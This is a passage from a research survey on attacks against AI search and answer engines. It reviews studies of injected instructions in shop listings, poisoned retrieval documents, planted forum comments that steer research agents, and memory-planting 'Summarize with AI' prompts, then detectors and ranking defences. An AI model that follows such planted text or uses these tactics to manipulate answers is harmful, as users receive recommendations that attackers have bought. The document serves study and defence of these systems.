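| CORE, reason style | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.2 | 30.5 |
| Tree search | 40.0 | 57.8 | 86.5 | 77.5 |

Moving the listing later in the input helped it with the reranker but hurt it with the generator. The same model did both jobs, so the difference must come from the prompts. The reranker's prompt puts each listing in its own turn and requests the ranking at the end, so the tenth listing is right next to the request. The generator gets a single list of products, and recommenders tend to favour the first ones in a list, as the Berkeley team found in 2024.

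The frozen-context test put the listing in tenth place, where the reranker was easiest to influence. In the full pipeline, a listing that survives retrieval can land anywhere in the top ten, and the planted instruction loses more than half its effect when the listing moves from tenth to sixth. Yin and colleagues don't offer this as an explanation for the attack's weaker end-to-end results, but it fits their numbers.

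The experiment compared only two positions, both in the lower half of the list, so it can't show what happens near the top. It also moved only attacked listings. Clean ones may show the same pattern, in which case the preference would not be specific to attacks.

A reranker can either help or block an attack. With retrieval held fixed and all ten listings passed to the generator, adding the reranker raised the average success rate by 16.5 points, because it moved attacked listings up the list. Passing only the top five lowered the average by 4.6 points. The tree-search attack lost 17 points, more than any other. Its text was tuned on a recommender's answers, and the reranker often placed the listing sixth to tenth, so the generator did not receive it.

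### Optimized strings and the claim of a collapse

From tenth place, optimized strings won a recommendation in only 0.5% to 2.5% of searches in the frozen-context test, depending on the method and the retriever. The end-to-end range was the same. In a sample of 200 searches, half a percentage point is one search. Yin and colleagues write that optimized strings, like injected instructions, "largely collapse before reaching the generator", but this fits the injected instruction better than the strings, which rarely won even in the frozen-context test.

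Retrieval removed about a quarter of the listings that carried planted strings. But when an attack works 2% of the time, losing a quarter of its attempts lowers its success rate by only half a percentage point.

The strings still failed when the generator received the ten listings directly, without a retriever or reranker. The generator recommended the attacked listing, which was in tenth place, in 1.0% to 2.2% of searches, so the reranker wasn't the main obstacle either.

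One possible cause is the prompt. In *GEO-Bench*, strings optimized under one prompt lost most of their effect under another, and this generator's prompt is adapted from the one in the older experiments. The amount of search may also matter. Yin and colleagues halved the number of rounds for greedy coordinate gradient search to save computation, after a check on 50 searches showed little improvement beyond that point. They report 2,000 steps for StealthRank in one place and 1,000 in another.

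Even the 1% or 2% may not be a real effect. Any change to a listing can shuffle products that are close in rank, and the target could move into the top five but not out of it. A control with a harmless sentence of the same length would have shown how many listings move up by chance.

### One model family and one kind of shop

Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the reranker and the generator, to write CORE's text, and as the target for the optimized strings. They argue that a second model would have complicated the comparison, because each model puts different products in sixth and tenth place. That is reasonable for one experiment, but it leaves open whether the attacks would rank the same with other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked CORE's pages last on average in the test with 80 invented brands, so a reranker built on that model might well stop CORE, the attack that did best here.

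The listings contained only a title and bullet points. A real shop can also use ratings, sales and reviews from verified buyers, which a seller can't easily forge, so the rates for CORE may be too high for such a shop. Real systems may also reword the search, personalise results or check the answer before showing it, any of which could help or hinder an attack. Yin and colleagues found that a small detector, fine-tuned on examples of these attacks, caught nearly all of them.

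### Rewritten web pages in SAGEO Arena

Honest edits to a page go through the same stages as attacks. For *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test search engine over 171,003 web pages, collected by running 2,700 queries through Google's search interface. The engine uses BM25 to search the title, summary, headings, machine-readable markup and body text separately, then combines the rankings. A trained reranker from the Qwen3 family reorders the passages, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer with citations from the top ten.

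For each query, the researchers picked a page at random from those that had reached the generator. They had a language model rewrite the page without seeing the query, then indexed the new version and repeated the search. The table gives averages over ten rewriting methods, including most of the 2023 recipes, and the result for AutoGEO on its own.

| What the rewriting changed | Page in the retriever's top 20 | Page in the reranker's top 10 | Answer cites the page |
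|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Title, summary, headings and markup | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| All of these | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Body text, AutoGEO only | 37% | 58% | 39% |

Rewriting the body text reduced how often pages appeared in the top 20 at retrieval by about 9% in relative terms, and in the top 10 after reranking by 16%. Among the 2023 recipes, those that added technical or rare words did the most damage, because searchers use common words. For example, one rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines". AutoGEO, which performed best in its own tests, made pages much longer and lowered their retrieval rank by 22 places.

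The 16% figure overstates the harm. Kim and colleagues chose only pages already in the reranker's top ten, so the starting value was 100% and could only fall. Many of those pages were close to the cutoff, and 5.8% of them slipped from tenth place to eleventh. Even rewriting the titles and summaries, which made pages much easier to retrieve, left 17% of them outside the reranker's top ten. Any edit would therefore cause some of the loss. The fall in retrieval is better evidence, because the 58% could have risen or fallen.

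The loss also depends heavily on the retriever. With a dense retriever, body rewriting cut top-20 retrieval by only 2% on average, and AutoGEO's loss fell from 36% with BM25 to 2%. Most of the damage came from BM25's reliance on exact words, so the larger losses apply to engines that depend on word matching.

In a comparison of three rewriting models, Llama-3.3-70B wrote short pages packed with keywords, averaging 296 words to GPT-5-mini's 782. Llama's version ranked highest in retrieval 42% of the time, more often than either rival's. But it came first only 13% of the time at the reranker, compared with 63% for GPT-5-mini's version, and 7% of the time in the final answer, compared with 73%. Keyword-dense text helped pages get retrieved, but the later stages favoured pages that answered the question.

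Kim and colleagues then developed a method that treats the stages separately. It puts key names and numbers into the title and other structural fields and places the main claim at the start of the body. The method raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, the best result in their tests.

### False answers that fail at the reranker

Poisoning attacks, which plant false answers in a document collection, must also get past the reranker. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three published attacks in two kinds of system, one with only a retriever and a generator, and one that also split every document into short chunks and reranked them. The table gives the share of questions for which the generator repeated the false answer, as a range over six generators and three question sets.

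| Attack | Retriever and generator only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP, Nie and colleagues' own attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The older attacks tune a whole document to resemble the question. Chunking can then put the false answer in a different chunk from the words that match the question, and a chunk with only one of the two is a weak candidate for reranking. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk from an older attack kept about a third of the document's similarity to the question, while CRCP's best chunk kept about 80%.

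CRCP starts with a short, encyclopedic passage, written by a language model, that states the false answer in full. An algorithm then swaps words to raise the passage's score with both the retriever and a stand-in reranker, while checking that the passage still works when the chunk boundaries shift. CRCP succeeded 56% of the time without the reranker's score in its objective, and about 14% of the time when optimized for retrieval alone, which was no better than the older attacks.

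Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking together, so the table doesn't show the reranker's separate effect. Their longest chunks held 512 characters, roughly 80 words, and longer chunks would break up the older texts less. The rerankers were monoT5 and another small trained scorer, which take no written instructions, so the experiment doesn't test a prompted model.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same overall pattern. Reranking sharply weakened earlier poisoning attacks, but a new attack that makes very small changes to convincing false documents got past it, sometimes with a single planted document.

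Both new attacks were designed with the reranker in mind. The reranker stopped text that was written without accounting for it, but that is much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who prepares for it.

### Classic search spam and text aimed at the generator

Search companies have filtered spam for decades, and that work still protects engines that use language models. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this protection in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. Black-hat SEO means tricks that break search engines' rules, such as keyword stuffing and networks of sites that exist to link to one another. According to Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, the study found that retrieval removes these classic tricks, but manipulation aimed at the generator still works.

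That seems to clash with the Amazon experiment, in which retrieval hurt the instruction aimed at a model more than any other attack. The pages' starting positions may explain the difference. An edit lowers a page's retrieval score, but a page that starts with a high score can still be retrieved. The retriever kept 75% of the listings with an injected instruction when they had started in sixth place, compared with 59% when they had started in tenth, and the instruction succeeded twice as often from sixth. The maker of the Tarn, which deserves its place near the top, would therefore risk less by planting text than the Dune's seller would.

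Li and colleagues tested seven methods of rewriting pages, including AutoGEO, with an ordinary reranker in place. Each trial had ten candidate pages for a query, one of them rewritten by one of these methods. The reranker chose five pages, and a language model answered from them. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 50% of the answers used the rewritten page as a source.

These rewrites keep the facts of the original page and contain no instructions, so they don't resemble classic spam. The 50% doesn't measure the effect of the rewriting, because Li and colleagues compare defences with one another, not rewritten pages with their originals. A reranker can still learn to distinguish rewritten pages from originals. Retraining it, with no other defence, cut the rate on GPT-5.5 from 45% to 10%.

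## Live answer engines in 2026 and Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

In the 2024 tests on Bing and Perplexity, researchers nearly always told the engine where to find their pages. In two 2026 trials, a journalist and a university team each published text on the open web and asked the engines ordinary questions without telling them where to find it.

### A hot-dog ranking and the "best of" list

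Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, described the simpler trial in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* in February 2026. He spent about 20 minutes writing a page for his own website, titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", and ranked himself first. ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the false claim to anyone who asked, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers suggested the page might be a joke, so he added a line stating it wasn't satire.

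Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line, as Gizmodo pointed out in *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Germain's page was probably the only one the engines found that answered the question, so any ranker would have put it first. The engines' mistake was to present one unsupported page as an answer.

In a similar earlier case, according to ThePrint, a researcher posted two fake preprints about a disease that doesn't exist, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. By mid-April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the disease as intriguing and relatively rare, and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000.

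Companies use Germain's method to sell their products. A seller publishes an article ranking the best products in its category and puts its own first. The title matches a shopper's question almost word for word, and the article gives an engine a ranking to copy. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, traces public reports of the tactic to May 2025, when search consultants found such lists cited in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its results. A list on the company's own website was enough, and Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive called the tactic "remarkably simple".

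The Dune's seller could publish a list of the best boots for wide feet with the sandal at the top. Unlike the hot-dog page, that list would compete with other shops, rival lists and independent reviews.

### An invented concept on ten engines

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai compared topics with and without existing coverage. They tested six Chinese and four American engines in March and April 2026. They asked each engine 120 questions and recorded which websites it cited. For each engine, they then picked the most-cited site where they could post as ordinary users. Some engines had the same top site, so the team ended up with nine sites, including the video platform YouTube, the blogging site Medium and the Chinese portal Sohu.

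On each site, the team published one article on each of three topics: a made-up technical concept, a made-up product, and an opinion on an existing technology debate. The articles contained phrases and figures found nowhere else, so the team could recognise its own text in an answer. They then asked every engine five questions a day about each topic for a week.

| Topic | Engines that cited a planted article | Answers citing one, from the engine's first citation on | Answers repeating a planted detail, same period |
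|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages leave out the days before an engine's first citation and the engines that never cited a planted article. Over the whole week and all ten engines, 17.5% of answers cited one. If the answers were spread evenly over the topics, the rates were about 38% for the concept, 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion.

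An engine could also cite the text without using it. From the first citation on, Perplexity cited the articles on the concept in 37% of its answers but never repeated a planted detail, while Doubao, an engine from TikTok's owner ByteDance, repeated one in 66% of its answers.

A second round suggests that the concept's success was not just luck, despite the weak results for the other two topics. Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including foods, places and entertainment, and posted one article about each on three sites. Engines picked up nine of the ten topics, and a typical topic reached five engines. Across 2,100 answers, 32% cited a planted article.

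The opinion was the only first-round topic with plenty of existing coverage, and it did worst. That fits the idea that competing pages weaken the effect of planted text, though the topics also differed in other ways. Neither round included a crowded shopping query such as "waterproof boots for wide feet". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that commercial topics with more competition may require more posts or older accounts.

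The choice of website mattered more than the number of articles. For five obscure travel topics, the team put one article on a site that the engines often cited and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 articles before any engine cited it, and a self-hosted blog still had no citations a week after its fortieth article. Germain's personal website did much better with one page. His site may already have had some standing with search engines, but nobody has tested that explanation.

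The team deleted all the articles eleven days after publication, but Doubao still cited the concept in its answers on each of the next four days.

Liu and colleagues also bought the service from a vendor, paying \$14 to promote an invented medical-imaging method called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes the vendor had placed 13 posts on five Chinese sites, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour after the last posts went up, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was one purchase tested on one engine, for a term with no competition, so it doesn't show how often such vendors succeed. The team reported its findings to the operators of all ten engines. The operators of six, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google, acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider it in future work.

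### Planted comments and research agents

An attacker can also add text to a page that the engines already retrieve. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested this on research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. The Cornell Tech team ran 176 questions through three open agents, in 11 groups on subjects such as antivirus software and cancelling a Comcast subscription. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same public pages. OmniThink, for example, retrieved a single YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products.

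An attacker who finds such a page can post a comment on it and reach people who ask related questions, without knowing how they will phrase them. The team used software to alter Google's search results before the agent saw them, rather than editing live pages. Whenever the chosen page came back, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented business to the page's search snippet, the short extract shown with each result. Otherwise, the agent saw ordinary results.

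| Agent | Runs in which the edited page came back | Reports naming the invented business, all runs | Reports naming it when the page came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the last column. An attacker can't make a search engine return a page, so 22% to 37% is the better estimate of the success rate.

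In one run, the planted text praised a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin, Texas. The report recommended it alongside real restaurants and cited the edited Reddit page. How often this worked depended heavily on the subject. When the search returned the edited page, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the agent, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency.

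The design helps the attacker in two ways. Zhang and colleagues chose each page after seeing which pages the agents retrieved for the same questions, and a real commenter can't control which 25 or so words a search engine shows as the snippet. A second test avoided the snippet problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with 130 planted words at the end. With three pages edited per topic, the invented business appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

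All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and commercial products may behave differently. The team could study those products only through the sources they cited. Pages that the public can write on made up 12% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 cited by OpenAI's Deep Research. Planted comments would therefore have few visible routes into OpenAI's reports, although its agent may read pages it doesn't cite.

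People outside the laboratory already appear to be trying this. After an early version of the paper circulated, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements reported similar planted posts, and at least one community changed its moderation. The researchers then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM with a nonexistent compound planted in the search results, and the compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

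### Instructions to remember a brand

Another tactic doesn't depend on search. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button beside an article, and the button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant keeps a memory between conversations, that instruction may affect its recommendations weeks later, when the reader asks about something else.

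Microsoft's security researchers named this AI recommendation poisoning in February 2026, after finding such prompts from 31 companies. Counting the links shows how many firms are trying it, but not how many assistants stored the instruction. The text arrives as the user's own message, so it never passes through a retriever or reranker, and a filter on search results can't catch it.

### Where answer engines find their sources

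According to Google's guide for website owners, its AI features use the same index and core ranking systems as ordinary search, but the model also writes several related queries, a step Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for herbicides and ways to prevent weeds. A page can therefore be used in the answer without ranking well for the question the person typed.

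Martinez reviews several audits of the results. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from Google's ordinary top ten for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. When they compared results two months apart, 18% of the pages in AI Overviews overlapped, compared with 45% in ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini. Any two of the three shared only 11% to 18% of the pages that either returned.

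A domain outside the top ten for the original question may rank first for one of the related queries, so these audits don't prove that the engines prefer worse pages. They mean that a seller has more places to plant text. The Dune's seller need not outrank the ten best pages on waterproof boots, since a forum thread about bunions or a blog post about rainy walks might be enough.

On every engine that Liu and colleagues studied, six to ten of the ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. Reddit was the most-cited site on Google's AI search and on Grok, and YouTube was the most cited on Perplexity. The team tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites. Doing both was easy or moderately easy on 15 of them, and on 18, review took minutes or caused no visible delay.

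Engines favour different sites, which limits how many engines one planted page can reach. Wenxin, the engine of the Chinese search company Baidu, took 24% of its citations from sites connected to Baidu, about 14 times those sites' share on other engines.

In an audit that Martinez cites, ChatGPT answered without a web search in 58% of runs, and a newly planted page can't affect those answers. According to *What Drives AI Citations?*, engines also name brands that the model learned about in training. Both that knowledge and the retrieved pages change from week to week, and publishers can't observe these changes. In a study of 112 startups, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about their category.

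Outsiders also can't see which ranker runs inside these products. Google says its core systems retrieve the pages and its systems then review them, but its guide doesn't identify the models or explain how they order the pages. A planted page may succeed because the retriever found nothing else, because a language model ranked it higher for its wording, or because the generator relied on it. The live trials measure the combined effect of these causes, so they are weak evidence about language-model rerankers.

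### Google's clarification of 15 May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening of its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in the definition of spam. PPC Land describes the change as a clarification that applies existing rules to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The policies had not previously mentioned either product, and some marketers had treated AI answers as a separate area.

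Several of the practices Google names cover tactics described in this report. Google forbids hidden text, such as white words on a white background or a font size of zero, which rules out the tiny white instructions used against Bing in 2024. It also forbids keyword stuffing and scaled content abuse (generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings). Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. Google relies mostly on automated detection, but human reviewers can also impose a penalty, known as a manual action.

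Planted comments fit the named practices less well. The link spam rule mentions forum comments with optimized links, but the comment praising the Austin restaurant had no link. Another rule covers outside material that a site publishes mainly to exploit its own good ranking, but exempts forums and comment sections. The new general definition probably covers such a comment anyway. Enforcing it is awkward because the penalty would fall on the page that hosts the comment, not its author.

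Google (2026) announced its optimization guide on the same day. The guide recommends original, useful pages that Google can crawl and index. It also lists popular tricks that owners can ignore, including special files for AI models, splitting pages into small chunks, and rewriting text just for AI systems. Making a separate page for every related query counts as scaled content abuse if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

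The guide also discourages "inauthentic mentions", meaning praise for a brand that somebody has arranged to appear across the web. Google writes only that such mentions are less helpful than they might seem, because its ranking systems favour good content and other systems block spam. PPC Land mistakenly treats this passage as a prohibition in the spam policies. Ignoring the guide's advice doesn't by itself bring a penalty, which matters to a company that pays for mentions.

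Little is known about how Google enforces the rule. A spam update in March 2026 took 19.5 hours to roll out worldwide, and Google didn't disclose what kind of spam it targeted. Another followed in June. The owner of a site that loses traffic after such an update can't tell whether Google acted against the site's "best of" lists, its links or something else.

PPC Land expects detection to lag well behind the rule, as it has before. Google began penalising unnatural links algorithmically in 2012 but only started using its main machine-learning system against them in December 2022. Lily Ray sees a parallel with paid mentions and expects Google to get better at detecting them. Google has long experience with links, which are easy to count, but a favourable sentence in a forum looks the same whether or not somebody paid for it.

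### Other engines and regulators

In February 2026, Google and Microsoft's Bing both informally warned that keeping separate versions of pages for AI crawlers amounts to cloaking, the practice of showing search engines different content from what people see.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, into Google's policy on outside material. Google now applies that policy differently in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Elsewhere, a reviewer can penalise the offending pages. Within the area, Google may instead rank the part of a site that contains outside material separately from the rest, and eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation. Any search company that punishes planted text there may also have to show that it treats publishers fairly.

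General consumer law already covers some planted text. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews and barred companies from presenting review websites they control as independent. A self-promotional list that poses as an independent comparison could break that rule whether or not an AI engine repeats it, and CORE's invented buyer reviews are an even clearer case.

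Disclosure in AI answers is less settled. Advertising law generally requires a paid recommendation to be recognisable, but Martinez points out that sponsored or optimized text can shape an AI answer without an equivalent label. The position paper *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) puts disclosure among the main targets for governance.

### Four tests for telling optimization from manipulation

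Google's definition depends on what a publisher is trying to do, which is hard to establish from a page. Martinez proposes four tests that look mainly at the text, and an edit must pass all of them to count as honest optimization:

1. **Meaning:** do the facts and their qualifications stay true?
2. **Evidence:** can a reader verify the statistics, reviews and references?
3. **Instructions:** does the page inform its reader, without hidden commands to the model?
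4. **Disclosure and fairness:** is the commercial interest open, and does the page describe competitors without made-up criticism?

Germain's ranking is a good first example. As a second, suppose the Tarn's maker publishes a list of the best waterproof boots for wide feet and ranks the Tarn first.

| Test | Germain's hot-dog ranking | The Tarn maker's list |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Fails, because the ranking is invented | Passes if the boots have the fittings and waterproofing it states |
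| Evidence | Fails, because no results support it | Passes if it links to size charts, and fails if it invents a buyer's review |
| Instructions | Passes, because it contains no command to a model | Passes |
| Disclosure and fairness | Unclear: it was on his own site, but it ranked other people on invented grounds | Passes if the maker signs the list and describes the Fell accurately |

Germain's page fails even though a filter for injected instructions would find nothing in it. The Tarn's list is harder to judge because "best" is an opinion, and the first two tests can check only the facts behind it. The judgment therefore depends mostly on disclosure. But even if a maker signs the list, shoppers may not learn who wrote it, because an engine may repeat the ranking without the signature.

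The four tests and Google's policy can also give different results. Suppose the Tarn's maker publishes 200 accurate, signed pages, one for each way of asking about wide boots. Every page could pass Martinez's tests, but Google would treat the whole set as spam if the maker's main purpose was to sway rankings or AI answers.

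## Detecting planted text and hardening the ranker

To enforce a rule like Google's, a search company has to find planted text among a much larger number of honest pages. It can filter out suspicious pages before ranking or change the ranker so that planted text has less effect. Researchers have tried both, mostly against attacks not designed to beat the defence.

### Text perplexity

A perplexity filter removes pages whose perplexity is too high. It catches the gibberish that greedy coordinate gradient search produces but misses persuasive rewriting, because a language model usually writes that text and chooses likely words.

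Li and colleagues tested such a filter on their rewritten web pages, with the 2019 model GPT-2 as the scorer. They set the threshold so that 99% of 120 honest pages fell below it. The filter was nearly twice as likely to flag an honest page (252 of 5,544, or 4.5%) as a rewritten one (15 of 616, or 2.4%). It removed eight rewritten pages from the generator's top five, but four others moved up into it. The attacks' success rate stayed at 50%.

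Averaging over a whole page can also hide a short odd string, so some filters score ten tokens at a time and judge the page by the worst window. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a windowed filter on CORE's invented arguments and reviews. It caught 3% of the arguments and 5% of the reviews.

The threshold must also suit the collection. The threshold Yu and colleagues chose on their own data caught only 22% of the 1,776 published StealthRank strings. A threshold set on those strings would have caught 23% to 63%, depending on the model they targeted, but operators can't calibrate on attacks they haven't seen. An attacker who expects the filter can also optimize for fluency, and doing so improved the rankings of RAF's strings.

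### Guard models and rare attacks

A guard model classifies text as safe or unsafe. Yin and colleagues ran three public ones, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on the Amazon listings from their pipeline test. They also fine-tuned Prompt Guard, the smallest, on attacked and clean listings from 104 queries. The table gives F1 scores in percent on equal numbers of attacked and clean listings. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged listings that carry an attack) and recall (the share of attacked listings that the guard flags).

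| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reason style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 |
| CORE, review style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 |
| Tree search | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| Injected instruction | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| RAF | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 |
| StealthRank | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 |

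The public guards missed both versions of CORE, the two strongest attacks in the full pipeline. Prompt Guard looks for signs of injected commands, and CORE's text has none. The other two guards look mainly for harmful content, which an invented review of a panini grill doesn't contain.

The fine-tuned guard averaged 97%, but Yin and colleagues trained and tested it on the same seven attacks, so the result does not show how well it would detect a new one. CORE's texts also imitate a worked example in its prompt, down to the headings. The guard may have learned to recognize those headings, which a seller could change in a minute.

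Half the listings in that test carried an attack. On more realistic lists, where about one page in ten was attacked, the fine-tuned guard's F1 fell to 81%, and the share of its alarms that were false rose from 2.8% to 29.2%. Yin and colleagues attribute the rise to the scarcity of attacks, not to the guard flagging clean pages too often.

Their explanation covers most of the rise. If attacked pages make up a share *p* of the collection, and the guard flags a share *r* of the attacked pages and *f* of the clean ones, then

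$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,r}$$

The scores on equal numbers of attacked and clean pages imply that the guard catches about 97% of attacked pages (*r*) and wrongly flags about 2.8% of clean ones (*f*). If 100 of 1,000 pages were attacked, the guard would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag 25 of the 900 clean pages, so about 20% of its 122 alarms would be false.

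That leaves nine points unexplained. The false share was highest (34%) for the injected instruction, which retrieval removed most often, and lowest (25%) for CORE's reason style, which it removed least often. Some lists may therefore have contained no attacked page. Even if every such list stayed in the test, the expected figure would rise only to about 24%, so the guard probably flagged clean pages more often than before. Its training examples of clean pages were the original versions of the attacked listings, which had ranked sixth or tenth, and better-ranked listings may look different.

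Attacks are likely to be much rarer than one in ten in most collections. This is what the same error rates would do across the shoe shop's 40,000 pages:

| Attacked pages | Attacked pages caught | Honest pages flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 19,400 | 560 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 3,880 | 1,008 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 388 | 1,109 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39 | 1,119 | 97% |

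### Classifiers on unfamiliar topics

Error rates also change with the subject. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers on MS MARCO passages to detect planted queries, keywords and stray sentences. The classifiers differed only in the stray sentences in their training data, which were random web sentences for one and hateful sentences for the other.

The first classifier missed at most 2.2% of each kind of planted text on six of seven test collections. On TREC-COVID, which contains biomedical papers, it missed 9% of the random sentences and 13% of the hateful sentences.

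The second classifier did worse. It missed 12% to 26% of random sentences, which it had never trained on. It also missed over 10% of planted queries on SciFact and Climate-FEVER, although both classifiers had trained on planted queries in the same way. On FiQA, a collection of informal writing about finance, it flagged 12.6% of passages with no planted text. Tamber and Lin suspect that it mistook coarse language for planted hate speech.

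### Scoring how hard a page argues

CORE wins by giving the ranker reasons to choose a product, so Yu and colleagues built a detector for that. In their system, GPT-4o-mini reads each page and scores five persuasive devices from 0 to 1: appeals to authority, claims that everyone is buying, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. The page's score is

$$S = \max\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big), \qquad b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65)$$

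where $s_j$ is the score for device *j*, $w_j$ is its weight, and *m* is the highest of the five scores. The term $b(m)$ counts only when *m* is at least 0.65. The system flags a page when *S* reaches 0.55. A top score of 0.7 gives 0.53 and a top score of 0.8 gives 0.59, and the model scores in tenths, so in practice one device at 0.8 triggers the flag. The system then moves the page to the bottom of the ranking and records which device was responsible.

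On 1,152 CORE attacks, the detector flagged 90% of the arguments and 96% of the invented reviews. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest pages. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a page into the top three. Nearly all the misses were on informational web pages, where an argument sounds less like a sales pitch. It caught only 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews on those pages, compared with 98% and 100% on Amazon.

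A shop could instead paraphrase every listing or cut each one to 500 characters. On a smaller sample, both methods blocked as many attacks as SCI-Defense or nearly as many, but they pushed 4.0% and 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

Flagging long pages also worked well, since CORE's attacked pages were typically more than three times as long as honest ones. But when Yu and colleagues shortened the attacked pages to the length of honest ones, the length check did no better than chance. SCI-Defense hardly helped either, as the shortened attacks reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases without it and 15% to 19% with it. Shortening did weaken the attacks, which had succeeded 51% of the time at full length.

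SCI-Defense rarely flags planted text that makes no argument, even at full length. Listing every conceivable user and setting for a product improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches, and SCI-Defense flagged under 1% of those lists. It also flagged only 3% of pages with made-up statistics. Checking claims against the product's specifications works better for such pages, as it did for the 80 invented brands.

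Yu and colleagues have not yet tested an attacker who knows the scoring rubric. They used one model family to write the attacks, rank the pages and judge them, which may make the attacks easier to recognize, though a stronger judge from the same family did equally well. Three of the four researchers also created CORE. The website TopCited.ai already uses the defence.

### Letting documents vote for one another

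A ranker can also compare the candidates with one another. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, started from the observation that a planted document closely resembles the query but not the honest documents retrieved with it. GRADA links each pair of documents with a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \max\big(\mathrm{sim}(i,j) - \alpha\,[\mathrm{sim}(i,q) + \mathrm{sim}(j,q)],\; 0\big)$$

Here sim is a measure of similarity, *q* is the query, and α, set to 0.4, penalizes documents that look too much like the query. Suppose two honest pages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and similarities of 0.5 and 0.6 to the query. Their link has a weight of 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.1, or 0.36. If a planted page has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.35 to the first honest page, the weight between those two is 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.4, or −0.21. Because this is negative, they have no link.

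An algorithm adapted from PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by their links, then passes scores along the links between documents, which moves well-connected documents up the ranking and isolated ones down. GRADA retrieves ten documents, keeps the best five and makes no extra calls to a language model.

The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with one planted document per question. Each cell shows the percentage without GRADA, then with it.

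| Question set | Repeats a planted false answer | Follows an injected instruction | Answers correctly, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7 → 3.0 | 98.0 → 2.0 | 58.6 → 62.0 |
| MS MARCO | 46.5 → 8.5 | 88.0 → 1.0 | 76.0 → 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | 59.0 → 10.0 | 100.0 → 27.0 | 64.3 → 50.0 |

HotpotQA's questions require facts from several documents, which may have little in common. GRADA removes some of these documents, and accuracy on clean questions drops by 14 points. It could also remove a page that is the only one to report something.

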